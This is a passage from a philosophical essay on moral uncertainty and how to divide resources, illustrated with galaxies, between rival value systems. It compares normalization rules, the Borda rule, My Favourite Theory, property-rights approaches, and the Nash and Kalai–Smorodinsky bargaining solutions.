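The result also depends on which theory's scale we hold fixed. If we fix average utilitarianism's scale and apply the same uncertainty to total utilitarianism, total utilitarianism's factor is almost certainly 1, with a one-in-a-trillion chance of being 10^−100. The factor's expected value is then very close to 1, and total utilitarianism determines almost everything, even though the possible exchange rates and their probabilities have not changed.

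## The case that value systems cannot be compared

Several philosophers deny that there is an exchange rate between two moral theories, in which case there is no rate to be unsure about. Tarsney disagrees with them but gives an example that illustrates their reasoning. An agent can kill one person to save five. She has equal credence in classical utilitarianism and in an absolutist theory that forbids killing the innocent. To weigh the two theories, she needs to know how many lives she would have to save to make up for the killing. It is hard to imagine what could make seven the correct answer and six or twelve mistaken.

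### The sceptics' argument

Gracely (1996), in *On the noncomparability of judgments made by different ethical theories*, argues that it makes no sense to weigh one ethical system's support for an act against another's opposition, because different ethical frameworks generally involve fundamentally different views of the ethical world. When the most plausible system modestly supports an act that a less plausible one strongly condemns, avoiding the act seems cautious, but Gracely thinks we should simply follow the most defensible system.

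James Hudson also denies that rival theories have a common measure, in his argument about pleasure and self-realization in *Subjectivization in Ethics* (1989). Gustafsson's objection to equating the units of average and total utilitarianism comes from John Broome's *Climate Matters* (2012).

*In Defence of My Favourite Theory* (2014), by Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, reaches the same practical conclusion as Gracely, that a person should follow the moral theory in which she has most credence. This rule is known as My Favourite Theory. Moral theories don't usually include a comparison of their values with those of other theories, so someone who divides her credence between two theories isn't committed to any exchange rate between their values.

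This rule's recommendation depends on how we count theories. Suppose the linear view has a weight of 40%, and the other 60% is split equally between views on which 9, 10 and 11 galaxies are enough. The linear view is the favourite, and gets everything, only if we count the others as three separate views. Gustafsson and Torpman suggest treating two theories as one only if we are certain they will never recommend different actions, which makes these three separate.

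MacAskill raised a similar objection about someone who is almost certain that the worse off deserve extra weight, but unsure how much. Gustafsson replies that an arbitrary number is a fault in a theory, so it may be right for each version of the view to count for less. That reply is hard to accept when the versions belong to different people, who would lose everything because they couldn't agree on a number.

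### Different kinds of value and different units

Makins distinguishes two reasons to think that theories are incomparable. The Reference Problem is that some pairs of theories are about fundamentally different kinds of value. Neither theory describes its own kind in the other's terms, and no third theory converts between them. The Scale Problem is the lottery winner's difficulty with arbitrary units, and it arises even when two theories are about the same kind of value.

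The Reference Problem is the greater threat to a universal scale of choice-worthiness, since such a scale assumes that all theories are about the same quantity. It also means that shared principles can be used to compare only theories that value the same thing in the same way. For example, the linear view might value galaxies for the happy lives in them, while supporters of the all-or-nothing project think they have a sacred duty to complete it. It would then be a mistake to equate that duty with any number of happy lives.

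If only the Scale Problem applies, a shared value can still supply the unit. A universal scale could supply it too, if we knew how much credence to give each amplified version of a theory. But Gustafsson points out that the usual arguments for utilitarianism, such as the one from Harsanyi's theorem, don't favour any particular version.

Both problems count against the claim that the rescaled numbers measure how much there is to gain according to each theory, but neither refutes range or variance normalization as a fairness policy.

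### Do some comparisons seem plain?

Clara, who is certain that pleasure is good but unsure whether beauty is, seems able to compare her theories easily. Tarsney argues that one such case is enough to defeat the general objection to weighing theories by their stakes. Being unable to weigh them in some cases is no reason not to do it when we can. On this account, moral uncertainty is not a special case. Some uncertainties prevent comparison, but Clara's, like ordinary uncertainty about facts, does not.

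Gracely's claim is about ethical frameworks in general, so it may allow exceptions like Clara. But the reply doesn't help the agent who must choose between killing one person and letting five die.

In 2006, Jacob Ross suggested dealing with harder cases by starting from judgements about what it would be rational to do and working out which exchange rate they imply. For instance, if we are sure that the agent should kill one person to save a million but not to save two, the rate must lie in between. Tarsney objects that this doesn't explain why any rate is correct, which is what the sceptics were asking. A more formal version uses Harsanyi's theorem to derive a scale from the agent's overall judgements. Gustafsson replies that many sets of judgements satisfy the theorem's conditions, and choosing between them seems just as arbitrary as choosing a rate.

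### Gustafsson's sequential-choice argument

In 2022, Gustafsson argued against the rule he had defended with Torpman. He now thinks that, like variance normalization and the Borda rule, it can recommend a plan that is worse in expectation according to every theory.

Suppose someone has equal credence in two theories. She knows that a new paper contains a strong argument for one of them, but not which. When she reads it, her credence in the theory it supports will rise to 60%. If that is Theory 1, she will face the first choice below, and if it is Theory 2, she will face the second. (Gustafsson leaves the size of the change open, and 60% is one value that works.)

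| Option | Value on Theory 1 | Value on Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First choice, partisan option | 5 | 1 |
| First choice, compromise | 4 | 4 |
| Second choice, partisan option | 1 | 5 |
| Second choice, compromise | 4 | 4 |

In the first choice, My Favourite Theory selects the partisan option because Theory 1 has more credence and ranks that option higher. The Borda rule gives the partisan option 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points and the compromise −0.2. Under range normalization, the partisan option scores 0.6 and the compromise 0.4. Because there are only two options, variance normalization selects the same one. The second choice is the mirror image of the first, so all four rules select the partisan option there too.

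Before she reads the paper, she can evaluate her whole plan. If Theory 1 is true, the chance that the paper supports it is 60%, since (0.6 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6. On Theory 1, always taking the partisan option therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always compromising is worth 4. By symmetry, the same is true on Theory 2. So she knows in advance, without comparing the theories, that the partisan plan is worse whichever theory is correct. Multiplying all of Theory 2's values by 1,000 would change its expected values to 3,400 and 4,000, and compromising would still be better.

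A weighted sum with a fixed exchange rate never leads to this plan. In the first choice, the partisan option gains 1 unit on Theory 1 and loses 3 on Theory 2, so it wins only if a unit on Theory 2 is worth less than half a unit on Theory 1. In the second choice, it wins only if a unit on Theory 2 is worth more than two units on Theory 1. No rate meets both conditions. Gustafsson concludes that the weighted sum may be our best approach even if the rate is arbitrary, as long as we keep it fixed. He also leaves open whether it is irrational to be uncertain between moral theories at all.

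### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that each theory measures value on an interval scale and ranks plans by expected value, so it doesn't apply to merely ordinal theories, for which the case for the Borda rule is strongest.

It may seem odd that the paper's conclusion determines which choice she faces. Gustafsson has a longer example in which a chance event determines this instead. The partisan option is now worth 7 on one theory and 1 on the other, and the compromise is worth 6 on both. The rules select the partisan option only when it suits the theory that the paper supports. On Theory 1, there is a 60% chance that the paper supports that theory, and the outcome is then worth 7 or 6, which averages 6.5. Otherwise it is worth 6 or 1, which averages 3.5. The expected value is 0.6 × 6.5 + 0.4 × 3.5 = 5.3, which is still less than the 6 from always compromising.

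A defender of the rules might apply them once, to whole plans, and then follow the chosen plan whatever happens. At the start, Theory 1 favours taking the partisan option in the first choice and the compromise in the second, while Theory 2 favours the reverse, so neither favours always taking the partisan option. But Gustafsson objects that someone who sticks to such a plan ignores moral evidence she has since gained and lets options she can no longer reach affect what she does. It is also unclear why the moment when she made the plan should have special authority.

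The calculations for range and variance normalization also assume that we rescale the theories separately for each choice. The fixed prior that Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer keeps the exchange rate the same across choices, so the example doesn't affect their version. Gustafsson finds it implausible that what one should do now depends on the credences one started with, which may be right but is a different objection. The Borda rule can still fail with a fixed measure of options, because a step in its ranking may not always correspond to the same difference in value.

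Planning in advance is more attractive for groups of people. Suppose two groups have equal weight, each is certain of its own theory, and both expect 60% of the population to side with one of them soon. If each thinks the change is equally likely to go either way, the partisan plan is worth 3 to each group and always compromising is worth 4, so both would gain from a binding agreement to compromise. They could keep the agreement without ignoring moral evidence, since a change in the number of supporters need not be evidence for anything. But if each group is more than 75% sure that opinion will move its way, neither will agree to compromise.

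### Replacing a theory's values with desires

Makins tries to avoid comparing theories by using the agent's desires rather than the value each theory assigns to an option. For each theory, we ask how much the agent would desire the option on the supposition that the theory is true. We multiply the strength of each desire by the agent's credence in the theory and add the results.

For the lottery winner, who has 40% credence in the impartial theory, the strengths might be as follows:

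| | If the impartial theory is true | If the family theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | 80 | 40 |
| Family | 30 | 60 |

The charity then scores 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 40 = 56, and the family scores 48. All four numbers measure one person's desires, so changing the unit rescales them all equally and can't reverse the result. The method even works for absolute rules such as the Ten Commandments. For example, someone deciding whether to tell a friend the painful truth about his singing can ask how much she would want to avoid lying if lying were absolutely forbidden.

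Richard Bradley's work on decision theory suggests the objection that we can compare two options only on the same supposition, because a supposition is the standpoint from which we judge them. Makins replies that we compare options across suppositions all the time, as when we want to go to the beach if it is sunny but not if it rains. We also compare probabilities across suppositions. For example, it makes sense to ask whether rain in London, given rain in Leeds, is more likely than tuberculosis, given a positive test.

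The beach example is convincing, but the probability example is less so, because probabilities run from 0 to 1 on every supposition, whereas desires have no fixed top and bottom that would let us put them on a common scale.

The method also changes the question, because MacAskill and colleagues are concerned with people who want above all to do what is right, while Makins allows people to balance morality against self-interest. Someone can therefore give a demanding theory little influence just because she wouldn't care much about its demands even if it were true. Makins accepts that we might criticize her morally, but denies that she is irrational.

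### Dropping complete theories

In *Normative Uncertainty without Theories* (2020), Jennifer Rose Carr proposes that we divide our credence between hypotheses about how valuable the available options really are, rather than between theories. If all the hypotheses concern the same quantity, we can calculate an expected value without comparing theories.

Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, agrees that this works once the hypotheses share a unit, but asks what could justify giving them one. Suppose someone is unsure whether to eat fish because he can't decide whether the philosopher W. D. Ross or Peter Singer is right. He finds a blog post by Singer and a manuscript by Ross, each with a function that assigns values to his options. He can now ignore the theories and consider only the functions, but he has no reason to think they use the same unit.

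Inti's uncertainty comes from her own conflicting intuitions. If animal suffering is negligible next to human concerns, she rates eating the fish at 1 and avoiding it at −1, on a scale where a neutral act is 0. If animal suffering matters as much as human suffering, she rates eating it at −6 and avoiding it still at −1, because she sees no reason why missing a meal she craves should be better or worse under one hypothesis than the other. With equal credence in the two hypotheses, eating the fish has an expected value of −2.5 and avoiding it −1, so she should avoid it.

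Inti can compare the two hypotheses because she built both from the same unit. Aboodi points out that she could also compare them if she thought of them as theories, so the comparison doesn't depend on dropping theories. Dropping theories also doesn't help in the typical case, where people are uncertain because they trust different experts or disagree with their peers.

When different people divide resources, their values usually have no common unit. Followers of the linear and satiable views have developed their values separately, and describing those values as functions doesn't give them one. The groups could agree on a unit, such as the value of a galaxy full of happy lives, but they would then be using shared principles again to compare their values.

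Makins's method has a similar limit. It puts the theories one person considers on a single scale, but each person has a separate scale, so we still can't say whether one person's desire is stronger than another's. It could help an official who is unsure how to divide the galaxies, but the shares would depend on how strongly that official would care about each view if it were true. If the parties themselves have to agree on a division, they can bargain over it without first settling whose desires are stronger.

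## Dividing resources without comparing value systems

People who bargain usually start from what each of them owns. Suppose each value system owns a share of the galaxies equal to its weight, and may use that share or trade it. Two linear views with weights of 60% and 40% would then receive 60 and 40 of 100 galaxies. Range normalization, variance normalization and the Borda rule would each give the first view all 100. The 60–40 split depends only on the weights, so changing the units of either view's utility does not affect it.

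Some philanthropists already spend money roughly this way. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, cite the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which spreads its credence over several "worldviews" and gives each a share of the budget. In their example, Jane is giving away her fortune and can't decide between a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. If she has 60% credence in the first theory, they think she should spend 60% of the money on deworming.

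Giving each value system a fixed share of the resources can waste all of them. In a case called Procreation, Jane has equal credence in total utilitarianism and in anti-natalism, the view that creating people is gravely wrong. Her savings could fund a fertility charity to bring about two extra births or a contraception charity to prevent two. If she spends half the money as each theory recommends, the two donations cancel out, and on either theory the result is no better than spending nothing. Yet on both theories, buying bed nets against malaria would do some good. The two sides need a contract to avoid this waste, because even if the anti-natalist half went to bed nets, the other half would still do more good at the fertility charity, according to total utilitarianism.

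### Property and trade

In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, a paper from a 2022 research fellowship at the Happier Lives Institute, Lloyd models each theory as an agent who owns a share of the decision-maker's resources equal to her credence in the theory. The agents can spend their shares, exchange them or sign contracts, and the decision-maker should do whatever the agents would jointly do. The Moral Marketplace Theory of Kaczmarek and colleagues starts with the same shares, as did an earlier proposal by Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*. In both Lloyd's theory and the Moral Marketplace Theory, ownership gives each agent a fair share, and trade then removes waste because the agents accept only exchanges that benefit them.

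Lloyd's example of such an exchange has two stages. A decision-maker has 100 units of a resource to spend on goods D and E now, and will have another 100 to spend on E and F later. She has equal credence in two theories, which value a unit of each good as follows:

| | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Theory 2 | 1 | 2 | 10 |

Without trade, the first agent buys 50 units of D now and 50 of E later, while the second buys 50 of E now and 50 of F later. The result is worth 750 under each theory. But if the first agent controls all the spending now and the second controls all of it later, they buy 100 units of D and 100 of F, which is worth 1,100 under each theory. Multiplying all of Theory 2's values by 100 would turn its 750 and 1,100 into 75,000 and 110,000, and the exchange would be just as attractive.

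Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* describes a similar market in cosmic resources. In it, factions with different values race to build the first artificial general intelligence, and the winner will control everything that a civilization from Earth can reach. A risk-neutral faction values a 30% chance of everything as highly as owning 30% for certain, so we can treat each faction as already owning a share equal to its chance of winning. If one faction wants planets for their iron and another wants stars for their energy, both gain when the first trades its stars for the second's planets. Unlike Lloyd's shares, which reflect credence, these reflect power. Tomasik regrets that compromises reward power but sees no way to avoid it.

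When all galaxies are alike, there is less to trade. Suppose the linear and satiable views own 50 each. The satiable view can use only ten, so it neither loses nor gains by giving up the other 40. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a man has some credence in a demanding utilitarianism and the rest in a common-sense view that lets him either give to charity or buy a car. They allow him to spend the common-sense share of his money on either. That freedom seems reasonable in his case, but the same freedom with galaxies could leave 40 of them unused.

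The all-or-nothing view owns 50 galaxies that are useless to it unless it gets ten more. It could stake them all on a lottery that gives it 60 galaxies with probability p and otherwise gives the linear view all 100. The linear view then expects 100 − 60p galaxies, which exceeds its own 50 if p is below 83.3%. Both sides benefit from any positive p below that limit, so their willingness to trade doesn't determine which p they should agree on.

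### Nash's axioms and the product rule

John Nash proposed four conditions in 1950 for choosing among such agreements:

- **Scale invariance:** multiplying a party's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change the agreement.
- **Pareto optimality:** no other possible agreement is better for one party and at least as good for everyone else.
- **Symmetry:** parties in exactly the same position end up with the same utility.
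- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** removing a possible agreement that the parties would not have chosen does not change what they choose.

The last condition has the same name as Arrow's condition on rankings, but Arrow's concerns what happens when preferences change and the options stay the same.

Nash proved that only one rule meets all four conditions, provided the parties can also agree on lotteries and rank them by expected utility. The rule starts from the disagreement point d, the outcome that follows if the parties reach no agreement. Among the outcomes that leave nobody worse off than d, it selects the outcome x with the largest product of gains:

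[u₁(x) − u₁(d)] × [u₂(x) − u₂(d)]

Replacing u₁ with au₁ + b, where a is positive, changes the first gain to [au₁(x) + b] − [au₁(d) + b] = a[u₁(x) − u₁(d)]. This multiplies every outcome's product by a, so the choice stays the same.

The rule compares proportional changes in the parties' gains. Moving from gains of 4 and 4 to gains of 2 and 6 halves one party's gain and multiplies the other's by 1.5, so the rule rejects the move in any units. Kaczmarek and colleagues say that the rule favours equal gains, since the first pair has a product of 16 and the second a product of 12, but we can't say that two parties gain equally without a common unit.

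To apply the rule to Procreation, let f, c and m be the fractions of Jane's savings that go to fertility, contraception and malaria. Kaczmarek and colleagues give total utilitarianism and anti-natalism these values:

CW₁ = 10f − 10c + 3m

CW₂ = −10f + 10c + 3m

Without a contract, f and c are both 0.5 and m is 0, so both theories rate the disagreement point at 0. The product of the gains is then

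(10f − 10c + 3m) × (−10f + 10c + 3m) = 9m² − 100(f − c)²

The product is largest when m is 1 and the others are 0, so Jane should spend everything on bed nets. If we multiply all of anti-natalism's values by ten, the product becomes 90m² − 1,000(f − c)², and the answer is the same.

### Three versions of the bargain

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt had already applied Nash's rule to moral uncertainty. They use each theory's credence as an exponent on its gain. Instead of basing the disagreement point on ownership, they leave it open, to be chosen by which option gives the most satisfactory advice. In Moral Marketplace Theory, credence determines what each side owns, and each side's gain then has equal weight in the product.

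An advantage of the exponents is that the result doesn't depend on how we count theories. If a theory with a credence of 0.4 is split into two identical theories with 0.2 each, its gain g enters the product as g^0.2 × g^0.2 = g^0.4, as before. Kaczmarek and colleagues use the product without exponents and regard the difference as unimportant for their purposes. The difference can matter when there is a surplus to share. Suppose a contract creates 12 units of gain that two sides can divide in any way. Without exponents, the product is largest when each side gains 6. If we count the second side as two identical theories, its gain enters the product twice, and the best division gives 4 to the first side and 8 to the second. Moral Marketplace Theory therefore needs a rule for counting theories, much as My Favourite Theory does.

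Lloyd doesn't use the product at all, because it applies only to theories that rank gambles by expected utility. The replacement, Position Maximin, considers every agreement that is Pareto optimal and leaves nobody worse off than the disagreement point. Each agent names its favourite, then adds its second favourite, and so on, until some agreement is on everyone's list. For example, three agents might rank the possible agreements like this:

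- First agent: X, Y, Z
- Second agent: Z, Y, X
- Third agent: Y, X, Z

After two steps, Y is the only agreement on all three lists, so the agents choose Y. When the possible agreements form a continuum, each agent's list grows to cover the same fraction of them, and the result depends on how we measure those fractions. Lloyd assumes that every resource has a privileged measure, so that we count time in hours rather than hours squared. A privileged measure of galaxies is easier to accept than one over every possible option, which variance normalization and the Borda rule require.

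### The weighted product and 100 galaxies

Suppose two linear views would both get nothing if they failed to agree. If the first has weight w and receives x galaxies, the weighted product is

x^w × (100 − x)^(1−w)

Its logarithm is w ln x + (1 − w) ln(100 − x), which is largest when w/x = (1 − w)/(100 − x), which gives x = 100w. Each view's share therefore equals its weight. This is the same calculation as for two views with logarithmic utilities under the weighted sum. In effect, the product rule takes the logarithm of every gain before adding, so unlike the weighted sum, it doesn't give everything to the linear view with the larger coefficient.

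If the satiable view receives y galaxies and the linear view receives the rest, the product at equal weights is (100 − y) × min(y, 10). This product rises to 900 at y = 10 and then falls, so the satiable view receives 10 galaxies and the linear view 90. If the satiable view's weight is below 10%, its share again equals its weight. With a weight of 5%, it receives five galaxies, whereas range normalization would give it none.

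The weighted product gives less to views whose returns diminish gradually. In an example from Lloyd, a donor has 60% credence in a theory on which spending h% of the budget on global health has a value of √(h/100), and 40% in a theory on which value rises in proportion to spending on future generations. If bargaining fails, a lottery gives one theory the whole budget, with chances equal to their credences. For the first theory, a 60% chance of the whole budget is worth the same as a certain 36% of it, since √0.36 = 0.6. This weakens its bargaining position, and the weighted product gives it only about half the budget. Lloyd sees no reason why it should lose money just because its returns diminish. Under the property rights theory, it owns 60% of the budget and keeps that share, because no trade would benefit both sides.

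Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have a different worry about splitting. If two theories are both linear, the product rule ranks a 60 to 40 split of a budget equally with a lottery that gives the first theory a 60% chance of getting everything. They doubt that donors who like to split their money would be equally happy to toss a weighted coin for all of it. They are probably right about the donors, but this is a weak objection to the rule for dividing galaxies, because two linear views also value the split and the lottery equally.

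### Lotteries for things that can't be split

Kaczmarek and colleagues extend ownership to indivisible choices by giving each theory a lottery ticket, with a chance of winning equal to the credence in that theory. The winning theory determines the choice, but the theories can sign contracts before the draw. Suppose giraffes are trapped in one mineshaft and canaries in another, and both are about to flood. Blocking one shaft saves the animals inside it and drowns the others, while leaving both open saves some of each. Peter Singer's view gives a canary's life the same value as a giraffe's. Shelly Kagan's view gives it less, assumed in this example to be a quarter as much.

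| | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block the giraffes' shaft | 10 | 10 |
| Block the canaries' shaft | 20 | 5 |
| Leave both open | 16 | 8 |

With equal credences and no contract, the draw has an expected value of 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. An agreement to leave the shafts open whichever view wins has a higher expected value on both views, and is also the Nash bargaining solution.

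Sometimes the theories have nothing to agree on. If someone has 10% credence in a theory that requires pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others, and 90% in a theory that forbids it, the draw leaves a 10% chance of pushing him. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive", so the three offer a second version in which the decision-maker takes whichever option is most likely to win the draw.

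### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

The all-or-nothing view also needs a lottery, because 50 galaxies are worth nothing to it. Suppose again that neither side gets anything without an agreement. If the all-or-nothing view receives its 60 galaxies with probability p, the product of the gains is p × (100 − 60p), which is largest at p = 100/120, or 83.3%. The linear view's expected share is then 50 galaxies, the same as in an even split.

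Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed another solution in 1975. They find the most that each party could gain without leaving any other party worse off than at the disagreement point. Each party then receives the same fraction of its own maximum gain, and that fraction is as large as possible. Rescaling a party's utility changes its gain and its maximum in the same proportion, so this solution doesn't need a common unit either.

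At best, the all-or-nothing view could have its 60 galaxies for certain, and the linear view could have 100. If the all-or-nothing view gets its 60 galaxies with probability p, it expects a fraction p of its maximum, and the linear view expects (100 − 60p)/100 of its own. These fractions are equal when 1.6p = 1, so p is 62.5%, and the linear view expects 62.5 galaxies. If the satiable view and the linear view divide the galaxies instead, and the satiable view gets y of them, it gets y/10 of its maximum while the linear view gets (100 − y)/100. These fractions are equal when y is about 9.1.

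The table compares the two solutions with the normalized sums at equal weights. The first column shows how many galaxies the satiable view receives when its rival is the linear view, and the other two show the results when the rival is the all-or-nothing view.

| Rule | Satiable view's galaxies | All-or-nothing view's chance of 60 galaxies | Linear view's expected galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash product | 10 | 83.3% | 50 |
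| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 9.1 | 62.5% | 62.5 |
| Range-normalized sum | 10 | 100% | 40 |
| Variance-normalized sum | 10 | 0% | 100 |

Range normalization and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution both use the 0-to-1 scale here, because the disagreement point is also each view's worst outcome. But range normalization maximizes the sum of the scores, while Kalai–Smorodinsky makes them equal. If each side would instead own 50 galaxies when they fail to agree, both bargaining solutions give the all-or-nothing view only a 41.7% chance.

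Greaves and Cotton-Barratt explain that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution keeps Nash's other axioms but replaces independence of irrelevant alternatives. If we remove every division that gives the linear view more than 90 galaxies, Nash's solution still gives the satiable view 10, because neither side would have chosen the missing divisions. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the linear view's maximum falls from 100 to 90, and the satiable view's share rises from 9.1 galaxies to 10. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had defended this kind of dependence, arguing that what a party could hope for affects what it will reasonably accept.

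The axiom that replaces Nash's is monotonicity. Suppose new agreements become possible, and at every level of utility for the first party, the second can now have at least as much as before. If the first party's best possible result hasn't changed, the second party shouldn't end up with less. Nash's solution can violate this condition. For example, suppose each party could gain at most 1, and the best compromise gives both 0.75. Then a new agreement becomes available that gives the first party 1 and the second 0.7. The product of their utilities rises from about 0.56 to 0.7, so Nash's rule selects the new agreement, and the second party gets less even though its options only widened. If the parties can also agree to lotteries, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would raise both to about 0.77.

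Neither axiom is obviously more compelling, but Nash's answer seems better for the satiable view. Moving from 10 galaxies to 9.1 reduces that view's gain by 9% and increases the linear view's gain by only 1%.

### Contracts and changes of mind

Lloyd thinks that a person who has largely given up a theory shouldn't still be bound by contracts its agent made earlier. Instead, at each decision, the person should work out what the agents would have agreed to if she had always had her present credences and evidence.

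This exposes the theory to the argument that Gustafsson brought against My Favourite Theory. In the example of the new paper, the theory that the paper supports has 60% credence by the time the reader makes her choice. Lloyd also uses a draw for indivisible options, so she takes the partisan option with a probability of 60% and the compromise with a probability of 40%. Before she reads the paper, this plan has an expected value on Theory 1 of

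0.6 × (0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 4) + 0.4 × (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4) = 3.64

By symmetry, it is worth the same on Theory 2, while always compromising is worth 4 on both theories. A contract to compromise, signed before she read the paper, would prevent the loss, but under Lloyd's theory it wouldn't bind her afterwards.

### What if one side really has more at stake?

Scale-invariant rules prevent a view from gaining influence just because it assigns enormous stakes to choices. But they also ignore differences in stakes even when a comparison seems possible. Lloyd imagines someone who moves her credence from one theory to a version of it with stakes a hundred times higher. The amplified theory would determine many more of her choices under the weighted sum, but the move would make no difference under the property rights theory.

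Lloyd replies that such comparisons between theories are never true. We say that killing animals is much worse if they have rights than if they don't. Lloyd takes this to mean that killing animals is closer in seriousness to some benchmark, such as killing a person, if they have rights. The comparison with the benchmark is made within each theory. MacAskill and colleagues find it obvious that a human life has the same value whether or not utilitarianism also counts animals. Lloyd disagrees, because human life arguably has less value in a theory that sometimes calls for sacrificing people for animals.

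The benchmark explanation works well for animal rights, but not for the woman who becomes impartial between friends and strangers. Her two possible theories agree on every ratio between one act and another, so no benchmark within them can express the difference in stakes. Defenders of property rights could instead accept that some theories have more at stake, since among people, owning something doesn't depend on being the person who would enjoy it most. This principle is plausible for groups that must share resources, but less so for one person who suspects that eating meat is gravely wrong.

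Trade can help even in her case. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt distinguish two senses in which a choice can have high stakes. It may matter more on one theory than on another, a comparison that requires a common unit, or more than most other choices on the same theory, which doesn't require one. If the bargain covers more than one decision, the theory that condemns eating meat can prevail on that question by conceding another that matters more on the permissive theory than a slightly tastier dinner. Each theory then tends to prevail on the choices that matter most by its own standards, as in Lloyd's exchange of present spending for future spending.

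But such exchanges require each side to care more about some things than others. Two linear views dividing identical galaxies have nothing to exchange, because each view values all the galaxies equally. With weights of 60% and 40%, they would split 100 galaxies 60 to 40, even if the second view would gain a million times as much from each galaxy as the first.

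## Which options should count when the scale is set

If two linear views own shares of 60% and 40%, those percentages stay the same whether there are 100 galaxies or 1,000. The total amount of resources matters more under the normalized sums, because it determines which divisions are possible, and the possible divisions determine the scale.

### From 100 galaxies to 1,000

Suppose the parties find that they can reach 1,000 galaxies instead of 100. The all-or-nothing view still needs 60, and the linear view still values every galaxy equally. Under range normalization, 60 galaxies now make up 6% of the linear view's scale instead of 60%. If the all-or-nothing view has weight w, giving it 60 galaxies adds w to the weighted sum and subtracts 0.06(1 − w). It therefore receives them if its weight is above 5.7%, down from 37.5%.

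Variance normalization changes even more if we again count every division equally. The linear view's standard deviation rises from 28.87 to 288.7, so 60 galaxies are worth 0.21 standard deviations to it instead of 2.08. The all-or-nothing view's standard deviation falls from 0.49 to 0.24, because about 94% of the divisions satisfy it. Its project is worth 4.2 standard deviations instead of 2.04, and the weight the view needs drops from 50.5% to 4.7%.

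The table gives the weight each rival needs against the linear view. The last row assumes a content-based unit, under which the first galaxy is worth the same to the linear and satiable views, and the all-or-nothing project is worth 60 galaxies.

| Rule | Satiable view, 100 galaxies | Satiable view, 1,000 | All-or-nothing view, 100 | All-or-nothing view, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 9.1% | 1.0% | 37.5% | 5.7% |
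| Variance | 5.7% | 0.2% | 50.5% | 4.7% |
| Borda | 15.4% | 1.9% | 54.3% | 10.7% |
| Shared unit | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The linear view loses as much value by giving up 60 galaxies out of 1,000 as it did when there were fewer, because having 940 others doesn't make those 60 any less valuable to it. But it now gives up a smaller fraction of what it could have had, which makes the lower thresholds easier to defend as a matter of fairness. It may also seem right that a view with modest needs does better when there are more galaxies. Ownership has a similar effect, since a view with a weight of 6% owns 60 of 1,000 galaxies.

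That defence is weaker if the other 900 galaxies aren't part of the decision. Suppose the parties are dividing 100 galaxies today, and other people will divide the rest. An all-or-nothing view with a weight of 10% gets 60 of today's 100 if the range covers all 1,000 galaxies, but none if it covers only today's 100.

### Narrow and broad normalization

Narrow normalization, such as Lockhart's principle, computes a new scale for each decision, using only the options in that decision. Broad normalization computes one scale from all the decisions one might face. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord take both terms from Sen in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*.

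Sepielli suggested putting every conceivable option into one large set. But on many moral views, the value of an option depends on the alternatives. Saving one person may be fine if the only alternative is to save nobody, but wrong if one could save two by making the same sacrifice. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord therefore average over separate option sets.

They object to narrow normalization mainly because it doesn't let a theory treat some decisions as more important than others. Whether to lie may matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a Kantian, but narrow normalization gives both theories the same range or variance in that decision as in any other. The same problem arises if the parties hand out the galaxies one at a time. Each galaxy is then a choice between two options, and the view with more weight wins whenever the two views disagree. A satiable view with a weight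 of 20% would never receive a galaxy, although range normalization over all possible divisions of the galaxies would give it ten.

### How narrow normalization leads to cycles

The other objection is that narrow normalization can rank options in a circle. In the paper's example, someone has 40% credence in Theory R and 30% in each of Theories S and T.

| Option | Theory R (40%) | Theory S (30%) | Theory T (30%) |
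|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When there are only two options, every narrow statistical method picks the one with more credence behind it:

- Between A and B, Theories R and T favour B, which wins with 70%.
- Between B and C, Theories R and S favour C, which wins with 70%.
- Between C and A, Theories S and T favour A, which wins with 60%.

B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C. If the parties to a division compared three such proposals two at a time, the result would depend on the order. Starting with A against B and then putting the winner against C leads to C. Starting with B against C leads to A, and starting with C against A leads to B. Anyone who chooses the order can therefore get any of the three.

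A fixed scale removes the cycle. All three theories use the numbers 0, 1 and 2, so range and variance normalization over the three options scale them equally. The weighted sums are 0.9 for A, 1.0 for B and 1.1 for C. C now beats A because the fixed scale, unlike the narrow method, reflects that Theory R rates C two units above A, while Theories S and T rate A only one unit above C.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord consider the cycles a reason to reject narrow normalization, though not necessarily a decisive one. They also admit that the broad version is much harder to use, because it requires knowing roughly where an option lies in the distribution of all possible options, according to every theory, whereas the narrow version requires only the options at hand. They reply that they are looking for a criterion for what is correct to do, and that people may need a different rule for making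 decisions in practice.

This reply is reasonable for one person's moral uncertainty but less helpful when rival groups have to accept the result, because a group that loses galaxies will want to check the calculation. If nobody knows the distribution, each group can propose one that favours its own view.

### What if the universe turns out to be larger?

Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, object to range normalization because it depends on how much of the universe we can affect. They also reject other rules that set the distance between two particular outcomes, such as extinction and the best feasible future, equal across views. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the affectable universe is over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under such a rule, this discovery would have cut the influence of unbounded views, on which value has no upper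 limit, to less than a billionth of what it was. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it absurd that this would have happened even in decisions whose effects were the same as before.

In the running example, a stock a billion times larger would contain 100 billion galaxies. The all-or-nothing view would then receive its 60 galaxies under range normalization if its weight were above about 6 in 10 billion.

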